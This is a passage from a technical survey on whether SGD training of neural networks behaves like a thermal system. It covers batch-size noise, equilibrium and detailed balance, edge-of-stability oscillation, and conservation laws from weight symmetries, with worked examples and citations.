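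Critics have raised this objection to many such comparisons, and have also complained that large-batch runs get too few steps. Smith, Elsen and De (*On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, 2020) therefore tuned the settings carefully for a range of popular models. Small and moderately large batches still did substantially better on new data than very large ones, even with equal numbers of steps and when the large batches reached a lower training loss, so noise can help in a way that faster descent does not explain.

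Noise is not always necessary, though. In 2021 Jonas Geiping and coauthors trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with full batches and matched the accuracy of SGD after adding an explicit penalty to reproduce the effect they attributed to noise. The two findings are compatible if noise is one of several ways, and a convenient one, to steer training towards solutions that work on new data.

Large language models mostly see each piece of text only once or a few times, so they have less to gain from small batches. Nikhil Vyas and coauthors argued in 2023 that small batches do not bring the same advantage in a single pass over the data as over many. When every example is new, the network has little chance to memorize its training data, and noise mainly affects how quickly the loss falls.

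Batch size still matters a good deal for language models. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) reports that batches as small as a single example did at least as well as larger ones, and that plain SGD became competitive with Adam at small batch sizes. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) also found that carefully tuned SGD was competitive at small batch sizes, and they think gradient noise is key to the difference between the two optimizers. It's hard to attribute the success of small batches to the noise itself, though, because smaller batches also mean more steps for a fixed amount of text.

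Engineers have also used the noise to choose a batch size. An influential method from 2018, used by the developers of GPT-3, estimates the largest efficient batch from the ratio of noise to gradient. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, objects that this method depends on strong assumptions and measures the limit more directly. It found that the efficient batch size changes during training, which a single noise level for the whole of training would not capture. The team trained a language model with a billion weights to a slightly better loss in 43 per cent fewer steps by starting with small batches and enlarging them.

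*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) traces the problem to differences between directions. In a model with a bowl-shaped loss and noisy gradients, the right way to scale the learning rate with the batch size varies by direction, changing from the square-root rule to the linear rule as curvature increases relative to the noise. In one experiment, the researchers made the batch 16 times larger partway through training a language model, which made the loss worse than it would otherwise have been. Keeping small-batch updates in only the sharpest 0.001 per cent of directions removed up to 59.5 per cent of that gap over the next 8 per cent of training. Doing the same in an equal number of random directions barely helped. A single temperature for all directions could not explain why those few mattered so much.

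### Which uses of temperature survive

The ratio η/B still measures how noisy plain SGD is. When noise dominates each step, engineers can use the ratio to adjust the learning rate for a change in batch size, or the reverse. It doesn't require equal noise in all directions or a Gibbs distribution. It is harmless to call the ratio a temperature as long as nobody infers from the name that it has the other properties of a physical temperature.

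It also makes sense to give each direction its own effective temperature near a minimum, if the direction is steep enough for the weights to settle. The variance in these directions can be predicted from measurements of C and H, with a correction for finite steps where ηH is not small. But separate temperatures lack the main convenience of a physical temperature, that a measurement in one direction is enough to predict all the others.

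The Gibbs distribution exp(−L/T) does not describe ordinary SGD. Unequal noise is enough to rule it out near a minimum, and noise that changes with the loss rules it out for comparing distant minima. Theorists who need this distribution can multiply the gradient by the inverse of C near a minimum, or use Langevin training, which adds equal noise to every weight. Both methods give a real temperature by changing the training procedure, so theorists still have to show that their results apply to networks trained in the usual way.

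## Does training reach equilibrium, and which methods need it to?

Even when training noise has a real temperature, the Gibbs distribution describes the weights only once they have reached equilibrium. Training can fail to reach equilibrium because it ends before the weights reach a stationary state, or because the stationary state they reach lacks detailed balance, so probability currents still circulate. Some methods need both stationarity and detailed balance, others need only stationarity, and several need neither.

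### How noise makes the weights circulate

Take two weights, x and y, with the loss ½x² + 5y², so the curvature is 1 along x and 10 along y. Suppose the noise always kicks both weights by the same amount in the same direction. A large kick from the minimum takes them to (1, 1). Gradient flow then shrinks x as exp(−t) and y as exp(−10t), so at t = 0.3 the weights are near (0.74, 0.05). The weights move out along the diagonal, drop almost to the x-axis, and return to the minimum along that axis, making a clockwise loop. A kick to (−1, −1) also leads to a clockwise loop.

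Many small kicks have the same effect. If they add a variance of 2 per unit of time to each weight, as a heat bath at T = 1 would, the distribution of the weights settles into a tilted bell curve. The probability current circles the minimum clockwise about once every 2 units of time. Running time backward would reverse this current, so the stationary state is not an equilibrium.

Where the weights tend to be in this example also depends on more than the loss. The points (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) have the same loss, 0.7, so they would be equally likely under the Gibbs distribution. But the first is about three times as likely, because it lies on the side toward which the kicks tend to push the weights.

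Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, describe this preference with a potential Φ, chosen so that the stationary distribution is proportional to exp(−Φ/T) with T = η/(2B). SGD then minimizes the average of Φ, minus T times the entropy, which measures how widely the distribution spreads. They prove that Φ, like the effective potential of Bradley and colleagues, equals the loss only if the noise is constant and equal in all directions. In the example, Φ is about 0.75x² − 2.72xy + 7.47y². Any stationary distribution has some Φ of this kind, so part of their result is true by definition. Their substantial finding is that Φ and the loss can have different minima.

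A current near a minimum requires noise whose main directions differ from those of the curvature. If the kicks to x and y were independent, each weight would have its own temperature and there would be no current, however much the temperatures differed. Xie and colleagues found in experiments that the gradient noise C was roughly proportional to the curvature H, which suggests that such currents may be weak in real networks.

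Chaudhari and Soatto looked for currents in a small network trained on 7-by-7-pixel images of handwritten digits for 100,000 passes through the data. They recorded the weights after each pass and discarded the first 1,000 records. The successive changes in the weights contained extra slow oscillations, whereas those of a free Brownian particle would contain all frequencies equally. The weights also stayed correlated over long times. They take this as evidence of closed loops, but slow drift along nearly flat directions could have produced similar signs. A more direct test would be to plot pairs of weights against each other and look for steady circulation, as biophysicists do with beads on springs.

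They also suggest that SGD can settle into a loop around a saddle point, far from any minimum. Their example uses noise that is equally strong in every direction and a hand-constructed force with a rotational component. The gradient of a loss has no rotational component, so the example does not show that minibatch noise can cause such loops.

### Weights that travel after performance has levelled off

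The weights may not settle at all. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) took five image classifiers already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained them for ten more passes through the data. Performance had levelled off, but the weights kept moving. The length of each step stayed nearly constant, and the squared distance from the starting point kept growing as a power of the number of steps. For a particle that had settled in a bowl, the average distance would eventually stop growing.

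A rough calculation shows why ten passes may be too few. These networks train with momentum, so each step keeps a fraction β of the previous step's velocity. With learning rate η, a direction with curvature H needs about (1 − β)/(ηH) steps to settle. The standard settings for ResNet-18, one of the networks, were η = 0.0001 and β = 0.9, so a direction with curvature 0.01 needs about 100,000 steps. Ten passes through ImageNet with 256 images per step take about 50,000.

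Kunin and colleagues derived the average step length from a theory that assumes a stationary state in a bowl-shaped loss. After they fitted one constant to a single run of ResNet-18, the theory correctly predicted the step length for other learning rates, batch sizes and values of β, so the steep directions had apparently settled.

Kunin and colleagues also plotted the network's velocity against its position along two of its steepest directions, and saw noisy clockwise rotation, which they describe as broken detailed balance. But a weight on a spring in a heat bath is in equilibrium and rotates the same way on such a plot, because a positive velocity always carries it to the right. When velocity is one of the variables, the physical test for equilibrium plays the motion backward and also reverses all velocities, so the rotation in each direction is compatible with equilibrium. Kunin and colleagues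 give a good reason to doubt the closed loops of Chaudhari and Soatto. Different directions oscillate at unrelated frequencies, so the combined path should almost never close.

### A test that assumes only a stationary state

Yaida (2018), in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent*, derived a simple check on whether the weights have settled. A step of SGD changes the squared length of the weight vector from |θ|² to

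|θ − ηg|² = |θ|² − 2ηθ·g + η²|g|²,

where g is the minibatch gradient. In a stationary state the average of |θ|² does not change, so the last two terms must cancel on average. Since g equals the true gradient ∇L on average, this gives

average of θ·∇L = (η/2) × average of |g|².

In the one-weight model with its minimum at 2, both sides equal η/(2 − η). The derivation does not require Gaussian noise, small steps, a bowl-shaped loss or detailed balance. The two circulating weights above would pass the test, and so would a particle in equilibrium.

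Yaida tested the equation on a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained on handwritten digits, and on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. In both networks, running averages of its two sides converged. Convergence took longer at lower learning rates, and for the lowest rates Yaida trained the digit network for 1,000 passes through the data.

The two sides must agree in a stationary state, but their agreement does not prove that training has reached one. A slow drift along a flat direction with little noise contributes almost nothing to either side, so a network could pass the test while its weights were still drifting. The test is still useful for deciding when to lower the learning rate. Yaida cut the rate by 10 per cent each time the two sides agreed to within 1 per cent, and reached accuracies comparable to those of a schedule fixed in advance.

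With some losses, training can never reach a stationary state. The usual loss for classification keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in answers that are already right. With one weight, it can take the form log(1 + exp(−θ)), which has no minimum. Under gradient flow from zero, θ grows forever, reaching 6.9 after 1,000 units of time and 13.8 after a million. Yaida avoided this by adding a penalty on large weights.

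### Networks and glasses

Physicists have long studied systems that do not reach equilibrium in any practical time. When a liquid cools into a glass, its atoms keep rearranging, but more and more slowly. To detect this, physicists measure how far the atoms move between a time t_w and a later time t_w + t. In equilibrium, this distance depends only on t. In a glass, it also depends on the waiting time t_w, because atoms move more slowly in older glass, an effect called ageing.

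Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, made the same measurement on the weights of four networks, the smallest with about 60,000 weights. They compared the results with a standard model glass, the p-spin model, in which every group of three variables interacts with a random strength. Training had three stages:

1. The loss hardly changed, and the movement of the weights did not depend on t_w.
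2. The loss fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and the weights aged.
3. The loss approached zero and the ageing stopped, but the weights kept wandering along the bottom of the landscape.

Both the networks and the model glass seem to slow down because more and more directions become nearly flat. Neither slowed down because it had to cross barriers. The glass gets stuck at an energy well above the lowest one and would need an exponentially long time to go lower, whereas the networks reached almost the lowest possible loss.

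In the third stage, the statistics of the movement no longer change, but the stage is not quite stationary, because the distribution of the weights' positions keeps spreading if nothing constrains them in the flat directions. Baity-Jesi and colleagues also found that a network with too few weights for its data behaved like a typical glass. The comparison with glasses therefore applies better to small networks than to large ones that fit all their training data.

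### Oscillation without any noise

Equilibrium theory predicts that a system without noise comes to rest at a minimum. Networks often do not, even when every step uses the full gradient and so has no sampling noise. On a quadratic loss with curvature H, each gradient descent step with step size η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηH. If H exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the displacement changes sign and grows in size at each step. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and coauthors found that the largest curvature of a network's loss typically rises during full-batch training until it reaches about 2/η, then stays near that value. In this regime, which they called the edge of stability, the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods.

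A model with two weights shows how the curvature can stay near this value. In *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) study losses of the form c(y) + ½a(y)x², where x is the position across a steep valley and y is the position along its floor. One such loss is ½yx² + 0.005(y − 22)², where y is also the curvature across the valley. Its minimum is at x = 0 and y = 22, so the curvature there is 22. With η = 0.1, this exceeds the threshold 2/η = 20, and gradient descent cannot settle there.

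Whenever y rises above 20, the oscillation in x grows. The gradient along y contains the term ½x², so a larger oscillation pushes y back down. Gradient descent that starts nearby ends with y = 20 and x alternating between 0.2 and −0.2 forever. Halving the learning rate raises the threshold to 40, and the same model then settles at its minimum.

In 2024 Cohen and other coauthors turned this mechanism into a theory of "central flows", which are smooth equations for the path averaged over the oscillations. In the simplest case, the equation has the usual downhill term and a second term that pushes the average path towards lower curvature. The second term is weighted by half the variance of the oscillation, and the variance takes whatever value keeps the curvature at 2/η. They reported that these equations closely match the long-run path of real networks. The theory requires the oscillation to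 be much faster than the drift of the average path, but it does not involve a temperature or a stationary state.

### Runs that end before they settle

Engineers rarely hold the settings fixed long enough to show whether training would reach a stationary state. They usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which reduces the noise but also slows the approach to the new stationary state. With learning rate η, plain SGD needs about 1/(ηH) steps to settle in a direction with curvature H, so a learning rate ten times lower requires ten times as many steps. The weights may stay where they are along directions that have not settled when the learning rate drops, much as a liquid freezes into a glass when it cools too fast.

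Liu and colleagues found that cooling too fast, meaning lowering the learning rate too quickly, increased the final loss of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 10,000 steps, raising the learning rate for the first 2,000, holding it at 0.0006 for the next 7,000, and lowering it to a final value over the last 1,000. If the model had stayed close to a stationary state throughout, the lowest final rate should have given the lowest loss. Instead, the loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005 and higher at rates below that. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model leaving equilibrium when the rate falls too quickly.

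### Training that does reach a Gibbs distribution

Theorists who need a Gibbs distribution can use Langevin training. Helias and colleagues explain that, with a penalty on large weights, this distribution is also the Bayesian posterior obtained by updating a Gaussian prior over the weights on the training data.

The main doubt is whether the weights reach this distribution in a reasonable time. Ringel and colleagues suggest that the weights may spread slowly through the huge region where the loss is almost zero, or may have to find a narrow passage between two wide regions. In practice, they write, the network's outputs and the inputs to its neurons seem to settle well, in about the same time as the loss. They cite three groups of studies in which Gibbs predictions were accurate for networks trained with full batches and low learning rates for a reasonable number of passes through the data.

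A network's outputs can reach equilibrium before its weights do, because many settings of the weights give the same function. For example, if the output is abx, a and b can keep changing without affecting the output as long as ab stays constant. A theory of the outputs therefore requires only the outputs to reach equilibrium, which is a much weaker condition than requiring the weights to do so.

In special cases, ordinary minibatch noise also leads to an approximate Gibbs distribution. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adds minibatch noise to the deep linear networks of Saxe and coauthors. Under their assumptions about the weights, training still splits into one equation for each pattern in the data. If the target outputs contain random errors, the strength of each pattern in the network approximately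 follows a Gibbs distribution. Without those errors, the minibatch noise disappears once the network has learned the pattern, and the strength stops at its correct value. The calculation assumes detailed balance, which is a mild assumption here because a single variable on a line cannot circulate. Corlouer and colleagues also found that noise that varies with the weights described real runs better than constant, equal noise.

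Even a perfect equilibrium theory would not cover everything engineers want to know. Helias and colleagues note that the results of transfer learning (reusing a trained network for a new task) and curriculum learning (presenting the examples in a chosen order) depend on the path of training. A system's equilibrium does not depend on the path taken to reach it, so if training reached equilibrium, the order of the examples would not matter.

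### Following the path with dynamical mean-field theory

Physicists developed dynamical mean-field theory to follow systems such as glasses through time. It replaces a huge number of interacting variables with one typical variable, which feels a random force and a memory of its own past. Two functions determine the force and the memory. The correlation function compares the variable's values at two times, and the response function measures how much a push at one time changes the variable later. These functions must match the motion they produce. Mignacco and Urbani used the theory to measure the effective temperature of SGD.

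*Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (Li and Goldenfeld, 2026) studies linear regression with random inputs. It reports that the equilibrium relation between fluctuation and response holds when the model has fewer weights than training examples and fails when it has more.

The failure occurs because each gradient is a combination of the training inputs. With 2,000 weights and 1,000 examples, the gradients cover only 1,000 directions, and training never changes the weights in the other 1,000. Half of the effect of a random push to the weights is therefore permanent. In general, the permanent fraction is (α − 1)/α, where α is the number of weights divided by the number of examples. A heat bath would kick the weights in every direction and eventually erase all of the push's effect.

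The theory remains exact on both sides of the threshold in the limit of many weights and examples. Suppose the right answers contain random errors of variance 1, the true weights have a mean square of 1, and training starts from zero. The mean squared error on new examples is then as follows.

| Weights per example, α | Error on new examples | Lasting fraction of a push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
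| 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The error is infinite at α = 1 and falls again as the network grows, a pattern called double descent. Li and Goldenfeld's simulations with 1,000 examples agreed with their formulas.

Their theory assumes the step size goes to zero, and Yaida points out that minibatch noise then averages away. The errors in the table don't depend on the batch size or the learning rate. The result therefore concerns whether the outcome of training depends on its starting point, and it leaves open whether minibatch noise acts like thermal noise.

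Dynamical mean-field theory needs neither a stationary state nor detailed balance. It does need very many weights that behave alike, and data with simple, known statistics. It can also take a lot of computation, because the correlation and response functions depend on pairs of times, and a run of 10,000 steps has 100 million such pairs.

### Entropy production along a path

Stochastic thermodynamics, one of the main themes of Huang and Deng's review, also applies to systems out of equilibrium. It assigns heat, work and entropy to individual paths. The entropy production of a path measures how much more likely the path is than its reverse, and the average over paths is zero only in equilibrium. In principle, average entropy production could measure how far a training run is from detailed balance.

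The usual formulas for entropy production assume that the noise can produce the reverse of any path, however rarely. This assumption fails in the example with two weights because the kicks act only along the diagonal. No sequence of kicks can take the weights from the x-axis back along their path to (1, 1), so the entropy production is infinite. Minibatch noise can have the same problem. Chaudhari and Soatto found that in three small networks it acted in only 0.3 to 2 per cent of the available directions, and with N training examples it can never act in more than N directions. Adding a little noise of equal strength in every direction would make the entropy production finite, but its value would then depend on how much noise the researcher added.

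Some results in this field also require the system to start in equilibrium. Jarzynski's equation, for example, gives the difference in free energy between two equilibrium states from measurements of the work done in a fast change between them. It applies only if the system starts in equilibrium at a known temperature, and an untrained network does not.

### Free energy and language models

The free energy of a physical system is F = U − TS, where U is the average energy, S the entropy and T the temperature. In equilibrium at a fixed temperature, F is as low as possible. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) propose that SGD at a fixed learning rate also minimizes F, with the loss as energy. They measure U and S at many learning rates and, for each rate, look for a value of T that makes F lowest at that rate, rather than calculating T from the noise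 in SGD.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small network that could not fit all the training images and a larger one that could. Each run lasted 1.6 million steps, with the length of the weight vector held fixed. They estimated the entropy from the distances between 1,000 points along the path of the weights. In the small network, T rose smoothly with the learning rate. The larger network behaved similarly at moderate rates, but at low rates T fell towards zero during training and the network converged to a minimum. Mignacco and Urbani likewise found that the noise fades when a network can fit all its data.

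The test is weak because it compares F only between the distributions that SGD reaches at different learning rates, whereas equilibrium requires F to be lower than for any other distribution. Near a minimum, with constant noise and small steps, the variance in every direction is proportional to η, whatever the shape of the noise. With n weights, the average loss above the minimum is then proportional to η, and the entropy is (n/2) log η plus a constant. The fitted temperature dU/dS is therefore 2/n times the average excess loss, which rises smoothly with η. SGD would pass this test even if its noise were so uneven that the Gibbs distribution of the loss was a poor description of how the weights are distributed. Sadrtdinov and colleagues establish a regular trade-off between loss and spread, which requires a stationary state but not equilibrium.

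Liu and colleagues apply thermodynamic ideas to language models with an even weaker requirement, that only the steep directions across the loss valley be stationary. In their picture, the position across the valley settles quickly while the position along the river keeps changing, like gas molecules that adjust at once to a slowly moving piston. The theory predicts that noise in the steep directions raises the loss by an amount proportional to the learning rate.

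In GPT-2 small, the final loss was close to 3.145 + 110η, where η is the final learning rate, for the larger values of η. A final rate of 0.0003 instead of 0.0006 lowered the loss by about 0.033. Liu and colleagues estimate from the slope that about 5 million directions, or 4 per cent of the total, are steep.

They also derive equipartition, the equal sharing of energy between directions, but only by assuming that the noise is equally strong in all steep directions. The straight line in the data does not test this assumption, because for small steps plain SGD adds loss in proportion to η even when the noise is unequal. The estimate of 5 million depends on the assumption, so it is much less secure than the line.

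### What each method requires

| Method | Stationary state? | Detailed balance? | Other main premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs distribution of the loss | Yes | Yes | Constant noise, equal in all directions |
| One temperature from fluctuation and response | Yes | Yes | The same temperature in all directions |
| Yaida's relation | Yes | No | Minibatches drawn independently |
| Free energy with a fitted temperature | Yes | No | A reliable estimate of the entropy |
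| Valley loss proportional to the learning rate | In steep directions only | No | Slow movement along the river |
| Dynamical mean-field theory | No | No | Very many similar weights, simple random data |
| Central flows | No | No | Oscillation much faster than drift |
| Gaussian limit and lazy regime | No | No | Very wide layers |

Ordinary SGD does not reach equilibrium, so the first two methods cannot serve as general tools for networks trained with it. Langevin training makes both usable, at least for a network's outputs.

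Some calculations use the mathematics of equilibrium but don't require training to reach it. For example, Gardner's calculation of how much a simple network can memorize gives the share of all possible weight settings that fit the data, which doesn't depend on how anyone searches for them. Using such a calculation to predict the result of a search is riskier. For the p-spin glass, it gives an energy that the system doesn't reach in any practical time. For large networks, it would predict the training loss correctly, because training does reach the lowest loss. But many weight settings share that loss, and performance on new examples depends on which of them training finds.

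## Conserved quantities in training and how they break

Physicists can learn a lot about a system that never reaches equilibrium from quantities that stay constant. In neural networks, many parameter symmetries give combinations of weights that gradient flow keeps exactly constant, and theorists can often calculate how ordinary training changes them. The loss plays the part of energy, but under gradient flow it falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. Noether's theorem, which derives conserved quantities from symmetries, does not apply in its usual form because gradient flow has friction but no inertia.

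### A conserved quantity with two weights

Take again the linear network with two weights in a row, u and v, and let its task be to multiply the input by 1. Its loss is ½(uv − 1)². If r = uv − 1 is the error, the gradient is rv for u and ru for v, so gradient flow gives

du/dt = −rv and dv/dt = −ru.

The rate of change of u² is 2u × (−rv) = −2ruv. The rate of change of v² is 2v × (−ru), which is the same, so their difference h = u² − v² stays constant.

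The value of h determines where training ends. Every point on the curve uv = 1 has zero loss. A run that starts at u = 2 and v = 0.1 has h = 3.99, so it ends at u ≈ 2.06, v ≈ 0.49, the only point on the curve with positive weights and that value of h. A run that starts at u = v = 0.447 computes the same function at first, since uv is again 0.2, but it has h = 0 and ends at u = v = 1.

The conserved quantity h = u² − v² also determines how fast the network learns. The product z = uv satisfies dz/dt = −(u² + v²)(z − 1), and u² + v² equals √(h² + 4z²). Since h is constant, one equation for z replaces the two for u and v. At z = 0.2, the first run learns ten times as fast as the second. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) shows that conservation laws allow the same kind of reduction in some larger models, though only in very specific cases.

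### What a finite step does

Gradient descent with step size η replaces u by u − ηrv and v by v − ηru. In the difference of the new squares, the terms proportional to η cancel as before, but the terms proportional to η² do not:

new h = (1 − η²r²) × old h.

*The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) derives this exact formula and uses it to explain why finite steps tend to make the two weights more equal in size. From u = 2 and v = 0.1, the error is −0.8, and one step with η = 0.1 gives u = 2.008 and v = 0.26. This reduces h from 3.99 to about 3.964, a factor of 0.9936. Later steps have smaller errors and change h less, so h settles at about 3.95, 1 per cent below its starting value. With η = 0.01, h falls by only about 0.08 per cent in total.

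A step size of 0.5 cuts h roughly in half, to 2.07. Gradient descent could not have kept h at 3.99, because the curvature of the loss at that point of the curve is u² + v² = 4.46, above the stability threshold 2/η = 4. The error changes sign from step to step, and h shrinks with each oscillation until the weights settle on a part of the curve where the loss is flatter.

*Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) studies the same model with central flows, which are smooth equations for the average path of an oscillating network. While the weights oscillate at the edge of stability, h moves towards zero. When the oscillation dies out, h stops changing, generally before it reaches zero. In runs from three random starting points, the measured rate of change agreed with the paper's formula.

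Finite steps do not always bring weights into balance. Hofmann also treats a model in which u is a vector instead of a single number. If the error does not point along u, a finite step adds a positive amount to h, so weights that start balanced can become unbalanced.

Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight a little at each step, breaks the law even when the steps are infinitely small. It adds −λu to du/dt and −λv to dv/dt, so h decays as exp(−2λt). With λ = 0.01, h halves about every 35 units of time. But h × exp(2λt) stays constant, so a different exact law replaces the old one. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) prove that under mild conditions every law of gradient flow with weight decay comes from a law without it through a correction of this kind.

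### From symmetry to conservation

Multiplying u by a nonzero number and dividing v by the same number does not change the loss in the two-weight model. A small rescaling of this kind moves the weights in the direction (u, −v). The loss is flat in that direction, so the gradient is perpendicular to it, and so is the velocity under gradient flow. Hence u du/dt − v dv/dt = 0. The left side is half the rate of change of u² − v², so u² − v² stays constant.

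*Noether's Learning Dynamics* (Tanaka and Kunin, 2021) connects this argument to Noether's theorem. It adds friction to the equation of motion by multiplying the kinetic energy minus the loss in the action by exp(μt/m), where m is a mass and μ a friction coefficient. If the kinetic energy has the same symmetry as the loss, the momentum in the symmetry direction, which would be constant without friction, decays exponentially, like that of the puck on the rink. As the mass goes to zero, which gives gradient flow, this momentum vanishes.

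The conserved quantity h is therefore more like a position than a momentum. A puck that has lost all its momentum in one direction keeps its position in that direction, and h likewise keeps its starting value.

This also explains why some symmetries give no conserved quantity. In a linear network with one hidden layer of r neurons, any invertible r-by-r matrix can mix the hidden neurons if the next layer undoes the mixing. With r = 10, this gives 100 independent directions of symmetry, and the velocity is perpendicular to all of them. Yet for typical weights there are only 55 conserved quantities. The other 45 directions rotate the hidden neurons among themselves, and zero momentum in those directions does not keep any combination of the weights constant. For the same reason, a falling cat can turn over even though its angular momentum is zero throughout.

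### Laws for whole networks

Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* that a version of the two-weight law holds at every hidden neuron of a ReLU network. Under gradient flow, the sum of the squared weights into the neuron minus the sum of the squared weights out of it stays constant, for any training data and any differentiable loss. Summing over the neurons in a layer gives the same law for the total squared weights of neighbouring layers. If all the weights start small, these differences stay small, so no layer can grow much larger than its neighbours. Without such a law, one layer could grow indefinitely while another shrank, with no effect on the loss.

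Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, put this law in a common framework with two others.

| Symmetry | Where it occurs | What gradient flow conserves |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Weights just before a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and ignores any constant added to all the scores | The sum of the weights from each neuron to all the scores |
| Scale | Weights just before batch normalization, which divides a neuron's input by its typical size | The sum of the squared weights |
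| Rescaling | Weights into and out of a ReLU neuron | The difference between the two sums of squares |

These symmetries hold for every training example, so every minibatch gradient g is perpendicular to the symmetry direction, however noisy it is. For scale symmetry, that direction is the weight vector θ itself. By Pythagoras' theorem, a finite step then raises the squared length from |θ|² to |θ|² + η²|g|². Weight decay pulls it back, which gives

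d|θ|²/dt = −2λ|θ|² + η|g|².

Finite steps do not change the sums in the first row, and weight decay makes them shrink as exp(−λt). For rescaling symmetry, each step adds to the conserved quantity η² times the difference between the squared gradients of the incoming and outgoing weights. This change can be positive or negative.

Kunin and his coauthors tested these equations on VGG-16, an image classifier with millions of weights, over 100 passes through the Tiny ImageNet photographs. Single weights moved erratically, but the combinations followed smooth curves that matched the theory almost perfectly. For the version of VGG-16 with batch normalization, the theory covers 12,751 combinations. When they trained with very strong momentum, the sums of the weights just before the softmax oscillated like a weight on a spring, as the theory predicts.

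The match is less impressive for scale and rescaling symmetry because those equations contain the lengths of the gradients, which the researchers had to measure during training. These equations therefore describe training more than they forecast it. Only the curves for translation symmetry can be calculated from the starting weights and the training settings alone.

Breaking a conservation law can help training. When batch normalization follows the weights θ, only their direction affects the output, and a step turns that direction by an amount proportional to η/|θ|². Each step therefore turns θ less as θ grows, much as in optimizers that adjust their own step sizes. Tanaka and Kunin tested whether this matters by resetting the length of each filter (a small group of weights) to its starting value after every step. The reset made almost no difference at a learning rate of about 0.001, but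 at about 0.03 the networks trained without it were more accurate.

### Counting the laws

Marcotte and her coauthors (2023) work out how to count conserved quantities, which makes it possible to check whether the known ones are the only ones. A quantity is conserved for every possible data set if its gradient is perpendicular to every direction in which training could push the weights. To count the conserved quantities, one must also include directions that the weights can reach only by alternating between pushes, much as a driver can shift a car sideways into a parking space by steering while moving forwards and backwards. If there are D weights and k independent directions of both kinds combined, there are D − k independent conserved quantities.

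In the two-weight model, every push is along (v, u), so D = 2, k = 1 and there is one law. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases, the number of laws equals the number of hidden neurons, so the laws of Du and colleagues are the only ones. Such a network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 5,500 weights and 50 laws. These are far too few to determine the path of training, which also depends on the data.

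Their 2025 paper extends the count of conservation laws to modern architectures. A residual network adds each block's input to its output through a skip connection, which leaves the laws within a block unchanged. But under the theorem's conditions, no law links the last weights of one block to the first weights of the next. Rescaling those weights against each other would also rescale the signal that skipped the block, and so change the network's function. In a transformer's attention layers, some laws link the query weights to the key weights, and others link the value weights to the output weights. These are the only laws for a layer with a single attention head, but nobody has yet shown that the list is complete for several heads. The analysis also leaves out the normalization layers that transformers normally have.

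The choice of optimizer can matter more than the architecture. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) finds that with momentum, the conservation laws depend on time and velocity, and there are generally fewer of them. For a simplified version of Adam, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount, a numerical search found no conservation laws in attention layers or two-layer linear networks. The only exception was a network with one weight per layer, u and v, where |u| − |v| stays constant instead of u² − v². Developers often train language models with Adam, so the laws of plain gradient flow may be little help in understanding those models.

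With ordinary SGD, the conservation laws hold approximately. Marcotte and colleagues prove that, if the gradients stay bounded, the average change in a conserved quantity is at most a constant times the sum of the squared learning rates over all steps. When they trained ResNet-18, a residual network, on CIFAR-10 at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.005, the drift was proportional to the square of the learning rate. But these runs lasted only 50 steps, and the bound grows with every step.

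*Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports a relative drift in the conserved quantities of less than 0.003 per cent when the steps are tiny. With larger steps, the total drift grows as a non-integer power of the learning rate η, so adding up a drift proportional to η² for each step does not fully describe it.

### Noise that picks a value

In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025) show that minibatch noise drives a conserved quantity to a particular value rather than making it wander at random. They call this result the law of balance.

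This happens because each step changes u² − v² by η²(g_u² − g_v²), where g_u and g_v are the minibatch gradients for u and v. At a minimum, the average gradient is zero, but the gradients of single minibatches need not be. In the two-weight model, g_u is the error times v, and g_v is the error times u. If u is larger in magnitude, g_v is noisier, so on average v² grows more than u² and the difference shrinks. If v is larger, u² grows more, so the weights stop drifting only when u² = v².

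Suppose the target varies around 1 from example to example, with variance 1. With η = 0.01 and one example per step, h then shrinks by about 0.01 per cent per step and halves in roughly 7,000 steps. With minibatches of 100 examples, halving takes about 700,000 steps. Weaker noise slows the decay, but any lasting noise eventually drives h to zero, while gradient flow keeps it constant. A theory that treats noise as a small correction to gradient flow would therefore get the long-run value of h wrong.

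SGD also differs from a heat bath in that minibatch noise never pushes the weights along the symmetry direction, while thermal noise pushes them in all directions. When Ziyin and colleagues added noise of equal strength in every direction to gradient descent, u² − v² grew without limit, whereas SGD on the same problem brought it to zero.

If u and v are whole layers, the drift stops when the total gradient noise is equal in both, even if one layer's weights are larger. In a ReLU network with 200 hidden neurons, trained on artificial data with random errors in the targets, the gradient noise in the two layers came to match closely, but their sums of squared weights became only roughly equal.

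The law of balance depends on persistent noise. If a network comes to fit every training example exactly, the noise disappears and the quantity stays at whatever value it has reached. Training may also end long before the quantity would have stopped drifting.

### Compared with conservation laws in physics

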